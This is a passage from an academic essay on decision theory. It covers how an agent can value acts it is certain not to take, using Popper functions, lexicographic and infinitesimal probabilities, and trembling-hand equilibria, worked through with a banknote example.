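The last restates the multiplication rule for nested events. Halpern's version of Popper's system adds requirements on the list. For example, if an event is on it, so is every weaker event. Rényi's axioms don't require this, and neither version requires the list to include every act open to the agent.

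Game theorists use these functions because a player may need beliefs about a stage they are sure the game will never reach. Pierpaolo Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi, whose work Halpern discusses, condition only on information sets, which describe what a player could know when it is their turn to move. The choice between the two notes has only one information set, which covers both acts, so conditioning only on information sets would not supply a value for the $10 note alone.

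Other game theorists allow conditioning on every non-empty event in a finite set of possibilities. A conditional probability system of this kind has one distribution for each such event, and the multiplication rule relates these distributions to one another. The system gives every available act a value. Halpern credits Peter Hammond with showing that it is equivalent to a certain kind of ordered list of distributions.

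### A Popper function for the two banknotes

We can build a conditional probability system for the agent that is certain of taking the $5 note by giving it two layers of beliefs:

| | Takes $5, genuine | Takes $5, forged | Takes $10, genuine | Takes $10, forged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 layer | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| $10 layer | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

"Genuine" and "forged" refer to the $10 note, as before. The $5 layer contains all the agent's unconditional probabilities. The agent finds the probability of A given C by applying the ratio formula in the $5 layer if C has positive probability there, and in the $10 layer otherwise.

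"Takes the $10 note" has probability zero in the $5 layer, so the agent turns to the $10 layer and gets P(genuine | takes $10) = 0.9/1 = 0.9. The note's expected value is then $9, as it should be. But the agent uses the $10 layer only when the whole condition has probability zero in the $5 layer. The condition "the agent takes the $10 note or the $10 note is forged" has probability 0.1 there, since the note may be forged even though the agent takes the $5 note. Given that condition, the agent therefore stays in the $5 layer and is certain that it takes the $5 note and that the $10 note is forged.

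We can check the multiplication rule for any events A, B and C if "B and C" is possible. We write m for probabilities in the layer the agent uses for C.

*"B and C" has positive probability in that layer.* The agent uses the same layer for both conditional probabilities, and the product is

[m(A and B and C) / m(B and C)] × [m(B and C) / m(C)] = m(A and B and C) / m(C)

The right-hand side is P(A and B|C), as the rule requires.

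If "B and C" has probability zero in that layer, then P(B|C) is zero, so the product is zero whatever P(A|B and C) is. P(A and B|C) can't exceed P(B|C), so it is zero too.

If "B and C" is impossible, the left-hand side and P(B|C) are both zero, and we can treat the impossible condition as abnormal.

This construction solves one of the original difficulties. An agent that has settled on the $10 note can put the $10 layer on top and the $5 layer underneath. If it rechecks its decision, it can still compare $9 with $5. The value of the $5 note doesn't depend on the numbers in the $5 layer, because it pays $5 whether or not the other note is a forgery.

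An agent that starts out certain of taking the $5 note would make the same comparison and take the $10 note instead, so its prediction would be wrong. The same would happen whenever it values taking the $10 note at more than $5. With a different layer for taking the $10 note, its prediction could be right.

### Why the axioms leave the value free

The check of the multiplication rule didn't depend on the numbers in the $10 layer. Suppose we replace 0.9 and 0.1 with q and 1 − q, for any q from 0 to 1. The unconditional probabilities stay the same, and the rule still holds. (If q is exactly 0 or 1, one of the two $10 possibilities has probability zero in both layers, so we add a third layer containing only that possibility.) There is therefore a Popper function for every q, with

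P(genuine | takes $10) = q

V($10) = q × 10 + (1 − q) × 0 = 10q

The agent prefers the $5 note whenever q is below 0.5. With q = 0.3, it values the $10 note at $3, takes the $5 note, predicts its choice correctly and violates no axiom. The axioms let us give every act a value, but they don't justify that value, make it accurate or prevent a bad estimate from lasting.

One might hope that the agent's belief that its choice has no bearing on the note would determine q. On the usual definition, two events are independent if the probability of both is the product of their probabilities. Here that means

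P(genuine and takes $10) = P(genuine) × P(takes $10)

0 = 0.9 × 0

This holds for every q, so the agent needs a stronger condition, such as P(genuine | takes $10) = P(genuine | takes $5), which gives q = 0.9. That condition is right for an honest dealer but not for the one who swaps in a forgery, so the agent has to rely on its beliefs about the dealer.

Evidence about the $10 note may not help either. Suppose every morning, after the agent has taken the $5 note, an inspector examines the $10 note and finds it genuine on 900 mornings out of 1,000. The agent can learn from this record in its $5 layer. But to compute the probability that tomorrow's $10 note is genuine, given the record and that the agent takes that note, it must use the $10 layer. The axioms allow a $10 layer in which the record makes no difference, so q can stay at 0.3 indefinitely.

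Defenders of Popper functions can fairly reply that the ordinary axioms of probability don't determine how likely it is to rain either. Hájek claims only that conditional probability is basic, not that its axioms determine every value. But someone who forecasts rain badly will eventually see whether it rains, whereas an agent that wrongly sets q at 0.3 avoids the one act that would test it.

Brickhill and Horsten have a related worry, mainly about infinite sets, that the values of a Popper function may be arbitrary. They respond by proving that every Popper function closely matches a function that uses infinitely small probabilities. This is a good reason to think that Popper functions describe a genuine kind of probability, but the functions with q = 0.3 and q = 0.9 both have such a match. Makinson warns that specifying a two-place function for null events may be more arbitrary than choosing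 a sequence of approximations.

### Evidential and causal supposition

An agent can suppose an act evidentially or causally. According to Easwaran, Joyce and other causal decision theorists replace P(S|A), the probability of a state given an act, with something like the probability that S would be true if the agent did A. The multiplication rule distinguishes these two kinds of supposition if the act has positive probability.

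Newcomb's problem shows how. With the 90% reliable predictor from before, an agent that gives probability 0.25 to taking only the closed box gives 0.3 to the million being there. The probability of both together is 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. The multiplication rule requires

P(million | one box) × 0.25 = 0.225

This gives 0.9, the evidential answer. A causal theorist keeps the probability at 0.3, because the choice can't affect what is already in the box. But 0.3 × 0.25 is 0.075, which violates the rule. Causally supposing an act must instead leave unchanged the probabilities of whatever the act can't influence.

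If the agent is certain of taking both boxes, the multiplication rule no longer separates the two. The probability of the million is now 0.1, and two boxes are worth 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = $101,000. The agent could hold either of these values for taking only the closed box:

| | P(million given one box) | Value of one box | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor's reliability held fixed | 0.9 | $900,000 | One box |
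| Box's contents held fixed | 0.1 | $100,000 | Two boxes |

Each row is part of a Popper function, and these functions all have the same unconditional probabilities. An agent that is certain it will take both boxes can therefore follow the evidential formula and still get the causal answer, only because of the probabilities it has chosen conditional on a null event.

### A continuum of acts

With two banknotes, an act has probability zero only if the agent is certain not to take it. If an agent can bid any amount of money, or point an aerial in any direction, the possible acts form a continuum, and even an undecided agent must give all but countably many of them probability zero. Approximating an act by a narrow range of acts around it leads to the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox.

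The classic version uses a point chosen at random on a perfect globe, with the probability of any region proportional to its area. Suppose we learn that the point lies on a particular circle through both poles, and we want the probability that it is within 30 degrees of the equator. One-third of the circle's length is that close, which suggests 1/3. But half of the globe's area is within 30 degrees of the equator. By symmetry, the probability should be the same for every circle through the poles, and these probabilities should average to 1/2, so each must be 1/2.

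The two answers come from approximating the circle with different shrinking regions. A band of constant width gives 1/3. A wedge between two lines of longitude gives 1/2, because it is widest at the equator and narrows to a point at each pole. We can also choose new poles on the same circle, at the points where it crosses the old equator. The new wedges are narrowest at those points, so the probability of the same event falls to about 0.13.

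Easwaran follows Kolmogorov in concluding that conditional probability depends on the event, the condition, and the partition the condition comes from. For the globe, the partition might be the lines of longitude or the lines of latitude. Easwaran argues that any real use of conditional probability comes with a partition, and that in a decision the available acts provide it. An agent that chooses a line of longitude and leaves the latitude to chance should therefore use the answer for wedges.

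Popper functions don't depend on a partition, since they give one value for each pair of events. Easwaran shows how this can lead to a sure loss, using an infinite lottery in which every whole number is equally likely to win. An even number should have probability 1/2. But we can divide the numbers into groups of three, each with two even numbers and one odd. Given any one of these groups, the probability of an even number is 2/3. Suppose an agent charges 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if an even number wins. When it learns which group contains the winner, it will be willing to buy the ticket back for about 67 cents. It loses about 17 cents whichever group that is, and could have known this beforehand.

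Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld nevertheless reject dependence on a partition. They argue that a statistician who learns that two quantities are equal must be able to work out what follows from that fact alone. Easwaran replies that the alternatives matter even in simple cases. Two of three prisoners will be executed, and one of the three asks the guard to name another who will die. If the guard chooses at random when he could truthfully name either of the others, the chance that the prisoner who asked will survive is still 1/3 after the answer, though it may seem to have risen to 1/2, because it depends on which answers the guard could have given.

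Easwaran's approach works well for an undecided agent with a continuum of acts, but it doesn't help one that is already certain. Suppose an agent is choosing a bid x, and y is some unknown that affects the outcome, such as a rival's bid. If a density d(x, y) describes the agent's probabilities, the probability that y lies between a and b given a bid of x is

[integral of d(x, y) over y from a to b] / [integral of d(x, y) over all y]

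As long as the agent spreads its probability smoothly over the possible bids, the denominator is positive and the formula gives a sensible answer. But if the agent is certain to bid less than $5, the density is zero for every bid above $5, so the formula gives 0/0 for those bids.

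## Lexicographic and infinitesimal probabilities

The Popper function for the two banknotes had a second layer of beliefs, used for conditions that have probability zero in the first. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991) built a theory of choice from such layers in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty*. Their theory uses a finite list of probability distributions over the same possibilities, which they call a lexicographic probability system. The name comes from dictionary order, where the second letter matters only between words that share the first.

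### Ranking acts with a list

An agent with such a list first compares the expected utilities of its acts under the first distribution. If two acts tie, it compares them under the second, and so on.

Blume and colleagues illustrate this with a die that might land on a face, an edge or a corner. The first distribution gives each of the six faces probability 1/6, and the second gives each of the twelve edges probability 1/12. One bet pays $v if the die lands on face 1, and another pays $1 if it lands on face 2 or on any edge:

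| | Expected value, first distribution | Expected value, second distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on face 1 | v/6 | 0 |
| Bet on face 2 or an edge | 1/6 | 1 |

If v is 1.01, the agent prefers the bet on face 1 regardless of the edges. If v is exactly 1, the bets tie under the first distribution, and the agent chooses based on the edges. No value of v makes the agent indifferent. If the edges had any ordinary positive probability, the agent would be indifferent at some value of v above 1.

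The Archimedean axiom of ordinary expected utility theory rules out this behaviour. Suppose an agent prefers act X to act Y, and Y to Z. The axiom requires, among other things, that Y be better than a lottery between X and Z if the chance of X is small enough. Let Z pay $1 on face 2, Y pay $1 on face 2 or an edge, and X pay $2 on face 2. Y and Z tie under the first distribution, so the lottery is better than Y even if the chance of X is one in a billion.

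Blume and colleagues keep the axiom only for acts that differ in a single state. Within one state, the agent must still weigh a better prize against a smaller chance of winning, but it needn't trade gains on a face against gains on an edge. They prove that a list of distributions and a single utility function represent an agent's preferences exactly when those preferences satisfy this weaker axiom and the other standard ones. For an ordinary expected-utility agent, the list has one distribution.

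### Why weakly dominated acts lose

An act is weakly dominated if another act does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Ordinary expected utility theory allows an agent to choose such an act when it does worse only in states with probability zero. Suppose, unlike in the running example, that an agent is certain the $10 note is genuine, and the dealer offers a free guarantee that pays $5 if it is forged. The agent expects $10 with or without the guarantee, so may turn it down. If the second distribution gives "forged" positive probability, the agent accepts the guarantee.

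Weakening the Archimedean axiom isn't enough to guarantee this. If the list for the die has only two distributions, both give corners probability zero, so the agent might refuse a free prize for landing on a corner. Blume and colleagues therefore strengthen the axiom of state independence. The usual axiom requires the agent to rank prizes the same way in every state that matters to its preferences. The stronger form covers all states, so every state must matter and have positive probability somewhere on the list. For the die, adding a third distribution over the eight corners meets this requirement.

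A weakly dominated act then ranks below the act that dominates it, because the dominating act does at least as well under every distribution, and some distribution gives positive probability to a state in which it does better. In ordinary theory, the stronger axiom would amount to regularity, since every state would need positive probability. With a list of distributions, the agent can ignore edges and corners except to break ties.

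This caution is useful in game theory, where a player may not want to rule out any move by an opponent. In a companion paper, *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements* (1991), the same economists use the theory to characterise perfect and proper equilibrium, two stricter versions of Nash equilibrium.

### The banknotes as a list and with an infinitesimal

In Blume and colleagues' theory, an act assigns each state a lottery over outcomes, and the agent has probabilities only for the states, so it needs none for its own acts. A self-predicting agent can use a list that covers its acts as well. For the two banknotes, the list has two levels, and we can also combine them into one distribution:

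| | First level | Second level | Combined distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes $5, genuine | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9(1 − ε) |
| Takes $5, forged | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1(1 − ε) |
| Takes $10, genuine | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9ε |
| Takes $10, forged | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1ε |

To condition a list on an event, the agent discards every level in which the event has probability zero and applies the ratio formula in each remaining level. If the event is "takes the $10 note", only the second level remains, and it stays as it is:

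V($10) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

The last column is (1 − ε) times the first level plus ε times the second. Here ε is an infinitesimal, a number greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Infinitesimals obey the usual rules of arithmetic, so the agent can use the ratio formula directly:

P(genuine | takes $10) = 0.9ε / (0.9ε + 0.1ε) = 0.9

V($10) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

Both results agree with the Popper function built from the same two layers. Using 2ε or ε² instead of ε would have given the same value, since ε cancels.

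The methods differ slightly for some other conditions. Given "the agent takes the $10 note or the $10 note is forged", the Popper function left the agent certain that it takes the $5 note. The conditional list has the same answer at its first level but keeps its second level to break ties. In the combined distribution, the probability of taking the $5 note is

0.1(1 − ε) / (0.1 + 0.9ε)

This falls short of 1 by an infinitesimal. The ordinary number closest to it, which mathematicians call its standard part, is 1.

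An evidential agent compares the value of each note given that it takes that note, so it conditions on a different event for each. Blume and colleagues prove that a conditional list ranks acts correctly given a single event, but conditioning on two events can leave lists of different lengths. With infinitesimals, each conditional value is a single number, so the agent can always compare them. This gives it one reason to prefer the combined distribution.

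### When the formalisms are equivalent

Halpern works out how far Popper functions, lists and infinitesimal probabilities agree. If there are finitely many possibilities, each Popper function corresponds to exactly one list in which no possibility has positive probability at more than one level. The first level is the unconditional distribution. Each later level is the distribution conditional on the possibilities that have zero probability at every earlier level, and the list ends when the Popper function doesn't define probabilities conditional on what remains.

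Lists with overlapping levels can represent preferences that no Popper function can. Suppose two states are equally likely at the first level, and the second level gives all its probability to state 1. The agent prefers a $1 bet on state 1 to a $1 bet on state 2, but it prefers a $1.01 bet on state 2 to either. A Popper function can make the states equally likely or make one more likely by an ordinary amount, but neither produces these preferences. A distribution with infinitesimals can produce them by making state 1 infinitesimally more likely. Halpern proves that in finite cases, lists and infinitesimal distributions correspond one-to-one if we treat any two that produce the same ranking of acts as equivalent.

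With infinitely many possibilities, the result depends on countable additivity, the requirement that the probabilities of an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them occurs. Spohn proved in 1986 that Popper functions with this property still correspond one-to-one to lists. These lists may be infinitely long and need to satisfy only a looser rule about overlap.

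Without countable additivity, some Popper functions have no matching list. In an example that Halpern credits to Robert Stalnaker, someone picks a whole number at random, and conditional on any finite set of numbers, each member is equally likely. A matching list would need a level at which some number has positive probability. Every other number would then need the same probability at that level, and the total would exceed 1. An infinitesimal distribution can give each number probability ε.

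| Possibilities | Popper functions and lists | Lists and infinitesimal probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | One-to-one if levels don't overlap | One-to-one |
| Infinite, countably additive | One-to-one under a looser rule on overlap | Every list has a match, but not the reverse |
| Infinite, not countably additive | Every list of this kind has a match, but not the reverse | Every list has a match, but not the reverse |

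Hammond (1992), in *Elementary Non-Archimedean Representations of Probability for Decision Theory and Games*, gives four equivalent descriptions for the finite case. The agent's beliefs about the $10 note look like this in each:

| Description | Beliefs about the $10 note |
|---|---|
| Conditional probability system | P(genuine given takes $10) = 0.9 |
| List with non-overlapping levels | Second level: 0.9 genuine, 0.1 forged |
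| Logarithms of likelihood ratios | "Takes $10, genuine" against "takes $10, forged": ln 9, or about 2.2 |
| Ratios of polynomials in ε | 0.9ε/(1 + ε) genuine, 0.1ε/(1 + ε) forged |

The logarithm is plus infinity when comparing any possibility in which the agent takes the $5 note with any in which it takes the $10 note. The polynomials use 1 + ε where the combined distribution above used 1 − ε, because Hammond doesn't allow negative coefficients, but this doesn't change the conditional probabilities.

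Brickhill and Horsten's representation theorem also covers infinite cases. Every Popper function is infinitesimally close to some function with infinitesimal values, and the reverse holds for such functions if they satisfy regularity and a strong form of additivity. Brickhill and Horsten conclude that the two kinds of function are in a good sense interchangeable. Vann McGee drew a similar conclusion from an earlier theorem, but Halpern objects that ignoring infinitesimal differences also removes preferences that rely on those differences to break ties. The objection is fair in general, but it doesn't affect a choice between $9 and $5.

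### Independence

Infinitesimals do make it easier to express the belief that the agent's choice has no bearing on the note. With ordinary probabilities, the usual test of independence reduced to 0 = 0, whatever the probability q that the note is genuine given that the agent takes it. If taking the $10 note has probability ε, the test becomes

P(genuine and takes $10) = P(genuine) × P(takes $10)

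qε = [0.9(1 − ε) + qε] × ε

Dividing by ε and rearranging gives q(1 − ε) = 0.9(1 − ε), so q must be 0.9. An agent that regards its choice and the note as independent in the usual sense must therefore value the $10 note at $9.

This also helps the agent use the inspector's record of the $10 note. If the agent regards its choices as independent of the whole series of past and future notes, the record supports the same prediction about tomorrow's note whichever note the agent takes. The agent can therefore learn about the $10 note without taking it, though independence is still an assumption about the dealer.

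Hammond argues that lists alone can't handle independence properly. Suppose the agent is certain it will take the $5 note and, independently, certain that the lights will stay on. The separate lists for the act and the lights don't determine which belief is more likely to be wrong if exactly one is, and Hammond shows that a range of joint lists is compatible with them. Infinitesimal probabilities do determine this. If taking the $10 note has probability ε and a power cut has probability 3ε, multiplying the separate probabilities shows that, when exactly one belief is wrong, it is about three times as likely to be the one about the lights.

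The choice of infinitesimal then matters. Halpern describes two distributions that rank all acts alike but differ on whether two events are independent. Each event has probability ε in both distributions. The probability that both events occur is ε² in one distribution, which makes them independent, and ε³ in the other, which doesn't. Halpern therefore suggests a notion of approximate independence, under which learning that one event occurred changes the probability of the other by at most an infinitesimal.

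In the banknote example, this notion works in only one direction. If we learn that the agent takes the $10 note, the probability that the note is genuine stays at about 0.9 only if q is 0.9. But if we learn that the note is genuine, the probability that the agent takes it stays infinitesimal for every q. The agent should therefore ask whether taking the note is evidence about whether it is genuine, not whether the note's being genuine is evidence that the agent will take it.

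### Objections to infinitesimals

Many philosophers adopt infinitesimals to satisfy regularity, since infinitesimals separate very unlikely events from impossible ones. In *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* (2014), Easwaran argues that infinitesimals are unnecessary for this because a probability function already comes with a set of possibilities, so we can see that an event is possible even if its probability is zero. He also objects that the hyperreals, the best-known number system with infinitesimals, make many more distinctions than anyone's degrees of belief do.

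The first objection is only partly relevant to unchosen acts, because an agent can know that it could take the $10 note without knowing what the note is worth. But a Popper function can supply that value without infinitesimals, so Easwaran is right that they aren't strictly necessary. The second objection is weaker against Hammond's number system, which contains only ratios of polynomials in a single infinitesimal and is much smaller than the hyperreals.

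Alexander Pruss objects that infinitesimal probabilities are underdetermined. He proves that we can replace the infinitesimals in a regular distribution with others and keep all its intuitive features, so it is arbitrary to say that an event has probability ε and not 2ε. Emanuele Bottazzi and Mikhail Katz reply that his alternatives fall outside the class of distributions that mathematicians normally use with hyperreals, and that distributions within that class aren't underdetermined. A simpler reply for the $10 note is that ε cancels, so the choice of infinitesimal doesn't matter. The choice would matter for the power cut, where the agent compares two infinitesimal probabilities.

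Halpern raises a different problem, which is that preferences can change abruptly in the limit. Let ε be infinitesimal, and suppose that at step n, state A has probability 1/3 − 1/n, state B has probability 1/3 − ε, and state C has the rest. B is more likely than A at every finite step, because 1/n is larger than ε. In the limit, A has probability 1/3 and is more likely than B. An agent that revises its probabilities gradually could therefore prefer to bet on B at every finite step but on A in the limit. The difference in the limit is only ε, so this problem too affects only choices that are otherwise tied.

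### Where the second level comes from

In Blume and colleagues' theory, an agent's preferences reveal the second level. Suppose the agent can choose between a ticket that pays $1 if it takes the $10 note and the note is genuine, and a ticket that pays $v if it takes the $10 note. Both are worth nothing at the first level. At the second, they are worth q and v, so the agent's preference switches from the first ticket to the second as v rises past q. But these bets are on the agent's own act, so they can change what it does. Even without this problem, its preferences show only which q it has, and the axioms, like those for Popper functions, allow q to be 0.3 as readily as 0.9.

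Infinitesimal probabilities won't correct a bad estimate either. An agent that takes the $10 note with probability one in a million each morning will eventually take it and learn what it pays. If the probability is an infinitesimal ε, the average wait is 1/ε mornings, which is longer than any finite number of mornings.

Sometimes the situation gives grounds for the second level. Hammond describes a game in which player 1 can stop, so that both players get 1, or pass the move to player 2, who can then give both players 2 or both players 0. Suppose both are certain that player 1 will stop and that player 2 would choose 0. Passing has probability zero, so ordinary conditioning can't correct the belief about player 2 that keeps player 1 from passing. Hammond points out that player 2, if given the move, would get 2 instead of 0 by choosing 2 for both. Given a pass, that choice should therefore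 have probability 1, so passing is worth 2 to player 1 and stopping is a mistake.

De Vito (2025), in *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle*, applies similar reasoning to longer games. At every stage, each player has a distribution over the other players' strategies, which may include infinitesimal probabilities. De Vito calls these conditional non-standard probability systems. They allow a player to be cautious, giving every strategy the others could play positive probability, while treating some strategies as infinitely more likely than others. With ordinary probabilities, a player can treat one strategy as infinitely more likely than another only by giving the less likely one probability zero.

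De Vito's procedure first keeps only strategies that are optimal under some cautious belief. At the next step, players must also believe that the others' strategies passed the previous step. This means that, at every stage where some strategy that passed is still consistent with the moves so far, players must consider each strategy that passed infinitely more likely than all those that failed. The procedure then repeats. If a surprising move rules out the most sophisticated explanation of an opponent's play, the player adopts the next most sophisticated one that fits.

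De Vito proves that the strategies left after each step are exactly those that survive the same number of rounds of deleting weakly dominated strategies. An earlier definition by Heifetz and colleagues, which uses ordinary probabilities, leaves the same strategies. The infinitesimals therefore don't change which strategies survive, but they let De Vito describe the procedure as a series of increasingly strict requirements on beliefs, which the earlier definition did not do.

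In both Hammond's game and De Vito's procedure, a player has grounds for its beliefs about unexpected moves because the other players have goals and can reason about them. A banknote has no goals, so an agent that has never taken the $10 note must base its second-level beliefs about whether the note is genuine on what it knows about the note and the dealer.

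## Trembling-hand perturbations applied to one's own acts

Game theorists have another way to obtain probabilities conditional on a move that nobody expects. They suppose that every player has a small chance, called a tremble, of making an unintended move, so that no move has probability zero. They then let that chance shrink towards zero. Trembles began as a way to model other people's mistakes, but an agent can also use them to value its own unchosen acts.

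### Threats that nobody expects to carry out

The zero-probability problem arose early in game theory because whether a threat is credible depends on what would happen after a move that nobody expects. For example, a shopkeeper might threaten a price war if a rival opens a shop next door.

| | Rival's payoff | Shopkeeper's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 1 | 3 |
| Rival opens, shopkeeper shares the market | 3 | 1 |
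| Rival opens, shopkeeper starts a price war | 0 | 0 |

In a Nash equilibrium, no player would gain by changing only its own strategy. In one equilibrium here, the rival stays out and the shopkeeper plans a price war. The rival gets 1 by staying out and would get 0 by opening. The shopkeeper expects 3 whatever it plans, because the rival opens with probability zero. Yet if the rival did open, the shopkeeper would do better to share the market.

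In 1965 Reinhard Selten proposed that strategies should also form an equilibrium in every part of the game that is a game in its own right. This requirement, called subgame perfection, rules out the threat because sharing is the shopkeeper's best choice once the rival has opened.

*Refinements of Nash Equilibrium* (van Damme, 1991) describes a slightly different game in which subgame perfection does not rule out the empty threat. In the shop example, suppose the rival could open either a bakery or a café, with the same payoffs for both, and the shopkeeper must respond before finding out which. The shopkeeper's response no longer begins a separate game, because a separate game must start from a single known position, so subgame perfection does not test it. To calculate the value of each response, the shopkeeper needs the probability of a bakery given that a shop opens, but the probability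 that a shop opens is zero.

### Perfect equilibrium

Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, dealt with this by letting players make mistakes. Each time a player moves, there is a small probability ε of "momentary insanity". An unspecified psychological mechanism then picks the move, and every available move has a positive probability of being picked. If the player intends to make move c with probability s(c), and the mechanism picks c with probability m(c), the actual probability of c is

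(1 − ε) × s(c) + ε × m(c)

Adding such mistakes to a game produces a perturbed game. Every move now has positive probability, so the ratio formula always applies. In an equilibrium of the perturbed game, each player's intentions are the best available given everyone's mistakes. A perfect equilibrium of the original game is a limit of these equilibria as the mistake probabilities shrink to zero. It needs to be a limit for only one sequence of perturbed games, not every sequence. Selten proved that every finite game has at least one perfect equilibrium, provided players never forget what they knew or did.

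A two-by-two game shows how trembles rule out an equilibrium. Ann chooses the row and Bob the column, and Ann's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

There are two Nash equilibria, Top with Left and Bottom with Right. In the latter, both players get 0, but neither can do better by changing alone. Now suppose Bob intends to choose Right but chooses Left by mistake with probability ε. Ann's options are worth

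Top: ε × 1 + (1 − ε) × 0 = ε

Bottom: ε × 0 + (1 − ε) × 0 = 0

For every positive ε, Bob has some chance of choosing Left whatever he intends, so Ann prefers Top and never intends Bottom in an equilibrium of a perturbed game. The same reasoning applies to Bob and Right, so only Top with Left survives.

Ann's advantage from choosing Top shrinks to zero along with ε, so her two options are tied in the limit, and only the comparison for positive ε rules out Bottom. The second distribution in a lexicographic list breaks ties in much the same way and also rules out weakly dominated acts such as Bottom.

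### Sequential equilibrium and the limits of conditional probabilities

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, made beliefs part of the definition of equilibrium. Their definition includes a strategy for each player and, wherever a player may have to move, a probability distribution over what could have happened so far. A sequential equilibrium must satisfy two conditions:

- Sequential rationality: at every such point, the player's strategy is the best way to continue, given its beliefs there and the other players' strategies.
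- Consistency: the beliefs are limits of beliefs calculated by Bayes' rule from strategies that give every move positive probability, as those strategies approach the equilibrium ones.

For example, suppose the rival intends to stay out but opens a bakery by mistake with probability 2ε and a café with probability ε. If a shop opens, the probability that it is a bakery is 2ε/3ε = 2/3, and this is also the limit. If the probabilities are instead ε for a bakery and ε² for a café, the result is

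ε / (ε + ε²) = 1 / (1 + ε)

which approaches 1. Other trembles yield any probability between 0 and 1. Here they all lead to the same choice, because sharing the market is better whichever shop opens. But if the shopkeeper would rather fight a café and share with a bakery, its decision depends on which trembles we assume.

Milchtaich (2026), in *Agnostic Sequential Rationality*, objects that an equilibrium can rest on an arbitrary belief when others are equally reasonable. He proposes accepting strategies only if they form a sequential equilibrium under every consistent set of beliefs. His definition needs no trembles. Instead, the player explains an unexpected position by a set of deviations, no smaller part of which would have led there. However, some games have no equilibrium of this kind.

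Sequential equilibrium requires strategies to be optimal only in the limit, so it is weaker than perfect equilibrium. In the game between Ann and Bob, Bottom with Right is a sequential equilibrium because Ann's options are tied when Bob has no chance of choosing Left.

Roger Myerson used the same limits to define conditional probability systems. Hammond credits the idea to Kreps and Wilson. If we start with distributions that give every possibility positive probability, calculate all their conditional probabilities with the ratio formula, and take limits, the results are exactly the conditional probability systems.

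One direction of this equivalence holds because the ratio formula satisfies the multiplication rule, and the rule still holds in the limit, since the limit of a product is the product of the limits. For the other direction, we can recover a system from its layers. The system for the two banknotes is the limit of the earlier combined distribution as ε, now an ordinary number, shrinks to zero.

If a condition has positive probability in the $5 layer, that layer determines the limit. Otherwise the $10 layer alone determines it, and ε cancels. Systems with more layers need ε², ε³ and so on.

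Myerson's systems give an agent beliefs for every possible event. *Inertial Updating* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2023) calls this a complete theory of updating. But because of the equivalence, trembles allow every value for the $10 note that the axioms allow.

### From other players' trembles to one's own

Hammond gives a one-person example of the problem. With probability 1, a chance event ends the game with a payoff of 1. In the probability-zero case where the event doesn't happen, the agent can choose between 2 and 0. In advance, a plan to choose 0 is as good as a plan to choose 2, since both have an expected payoff of 1. Hammond notes that the agent could delete the zero-probability branch and decide what to do only if it got there. That works if only chance can lead to the branch, but if one of the agent's own acts leads there, deleting the branch removes an option, as happened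 to the evidential agent that left $100 out of its comparison.

An agent with several moves to make also has to decide how much to trust its later choices. Selten assumes that a player's mistakes at different moments are independent. As van Damme explains, we can therefore treat each moment of choice as if a separate agent controlled it. These agents all share the player's preferences, and each expects the others to choose rationally but allows for their mistakes. Selten calls this the agent normal form, and he defines perfect equilibrium for games with several moves by applying the earlier definition to these agents.

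In 1984 van Damme proposed an alternative, quasi-perfect equilibrium, in which players allow for other players' mistakes but ignore their own future ones. Hillas interprets this to mean that a player should not be uncertain about its own planned actions.

Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, give a one-person example in which the two definitions disagree. In dollars, suppose someone can take $5 now or wait and then choose between $5 and nothing. If they would choose wrongly later with probability ε, the options are worth

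Take it now: 5

Wait: (1 − ε) × 5 + ε × 0 = 5 − 5ε

Perfect equilibrium requires the player to take the money now. Quasi-perfect equilibrium allows the player to wait, because the player assumes they will make the later choice as planned. Blume and Meier find this odd, since waiting adds risk without any benefit.

In another example, ignoring one's own mistakes looks more sensible. A player can choose between payoffs of 1 and 0, or hand the choice to someone else who would get the same payoffs. If the player's chance of a mistake is δ and the other person's is ε, keeping the choice is worth 1 − δ and handing it over is worth 1 − ε. A player who thinks its own mistake is more likely therefore hands the choice over. This can happen in a perfect equilibrium, even though keeping the choice and picking 1 weakly dominates handing it over. In a quasi-perfect equilibrium, the player ignores its own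 possible mistakes, so it compares 1 with 1 − ε and keeps the choice. The game theorist Jean-François Mertens thought quasi-perfect equilibrium "far superior" for avoiding dominated choices of this sort.

Blume and Meier combine the two ideas by making the player's own future mistakes possible but infinitely less likely than other people's. They call the result perfect quasi-perfect equilibrium:

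| | Take $5 now or wait | Keep the choice or hand it over |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Now | Either, depending on the trembles |
| Quasi-perfect | Either | Keep |
| Perfect quasi-perfect | Now | Keep |

The disagreements arise only because the options are tied when nobody makes mistakes. Pimienta and Shen prove in *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium* that quasi-perfect and sequential equilibrium coincide in generic games, meaning for almost all payoffs. Together with an earlier result by Lawrence Blume and William Zame, this shows that perfect equilibrium does too. An agent choosing between $9 and $5 therefore doesn't need to decide which definition is right.

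Both definitions let a player value its current options without conditioning on its own current act. In Blume and Meier's version, the agent that is moving compares its options as if it were sure to carry out whichever one it picks. Trembles affect its beliefs about other players and, in a perfect equilibrium, about its own later moves. An evidential agent would have to use trembles to give positive probability to the acts it is now comparing.

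### The banknotes with an exogenous tremble

Suppose the agent intends to take the $5 note but takes the $10 note by mistake with probability ε. The tremble is exogenous if its occurrence is independent of everything else that bears on the outcome. In this case, that means the agent is no more likely to slip when the note is genuine than when it is forged. Given that the agent takes the $10 note, the probability that it is genuine is 0.9ε / (0.9ε + 0.1ε) = 0.9, just as it was with an infinitesimal. Here ε is an ordinary positive number, which we can make as small as we like:

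| ε | P(genuine and takes $10) | Value given that it takes $10 | Overall expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
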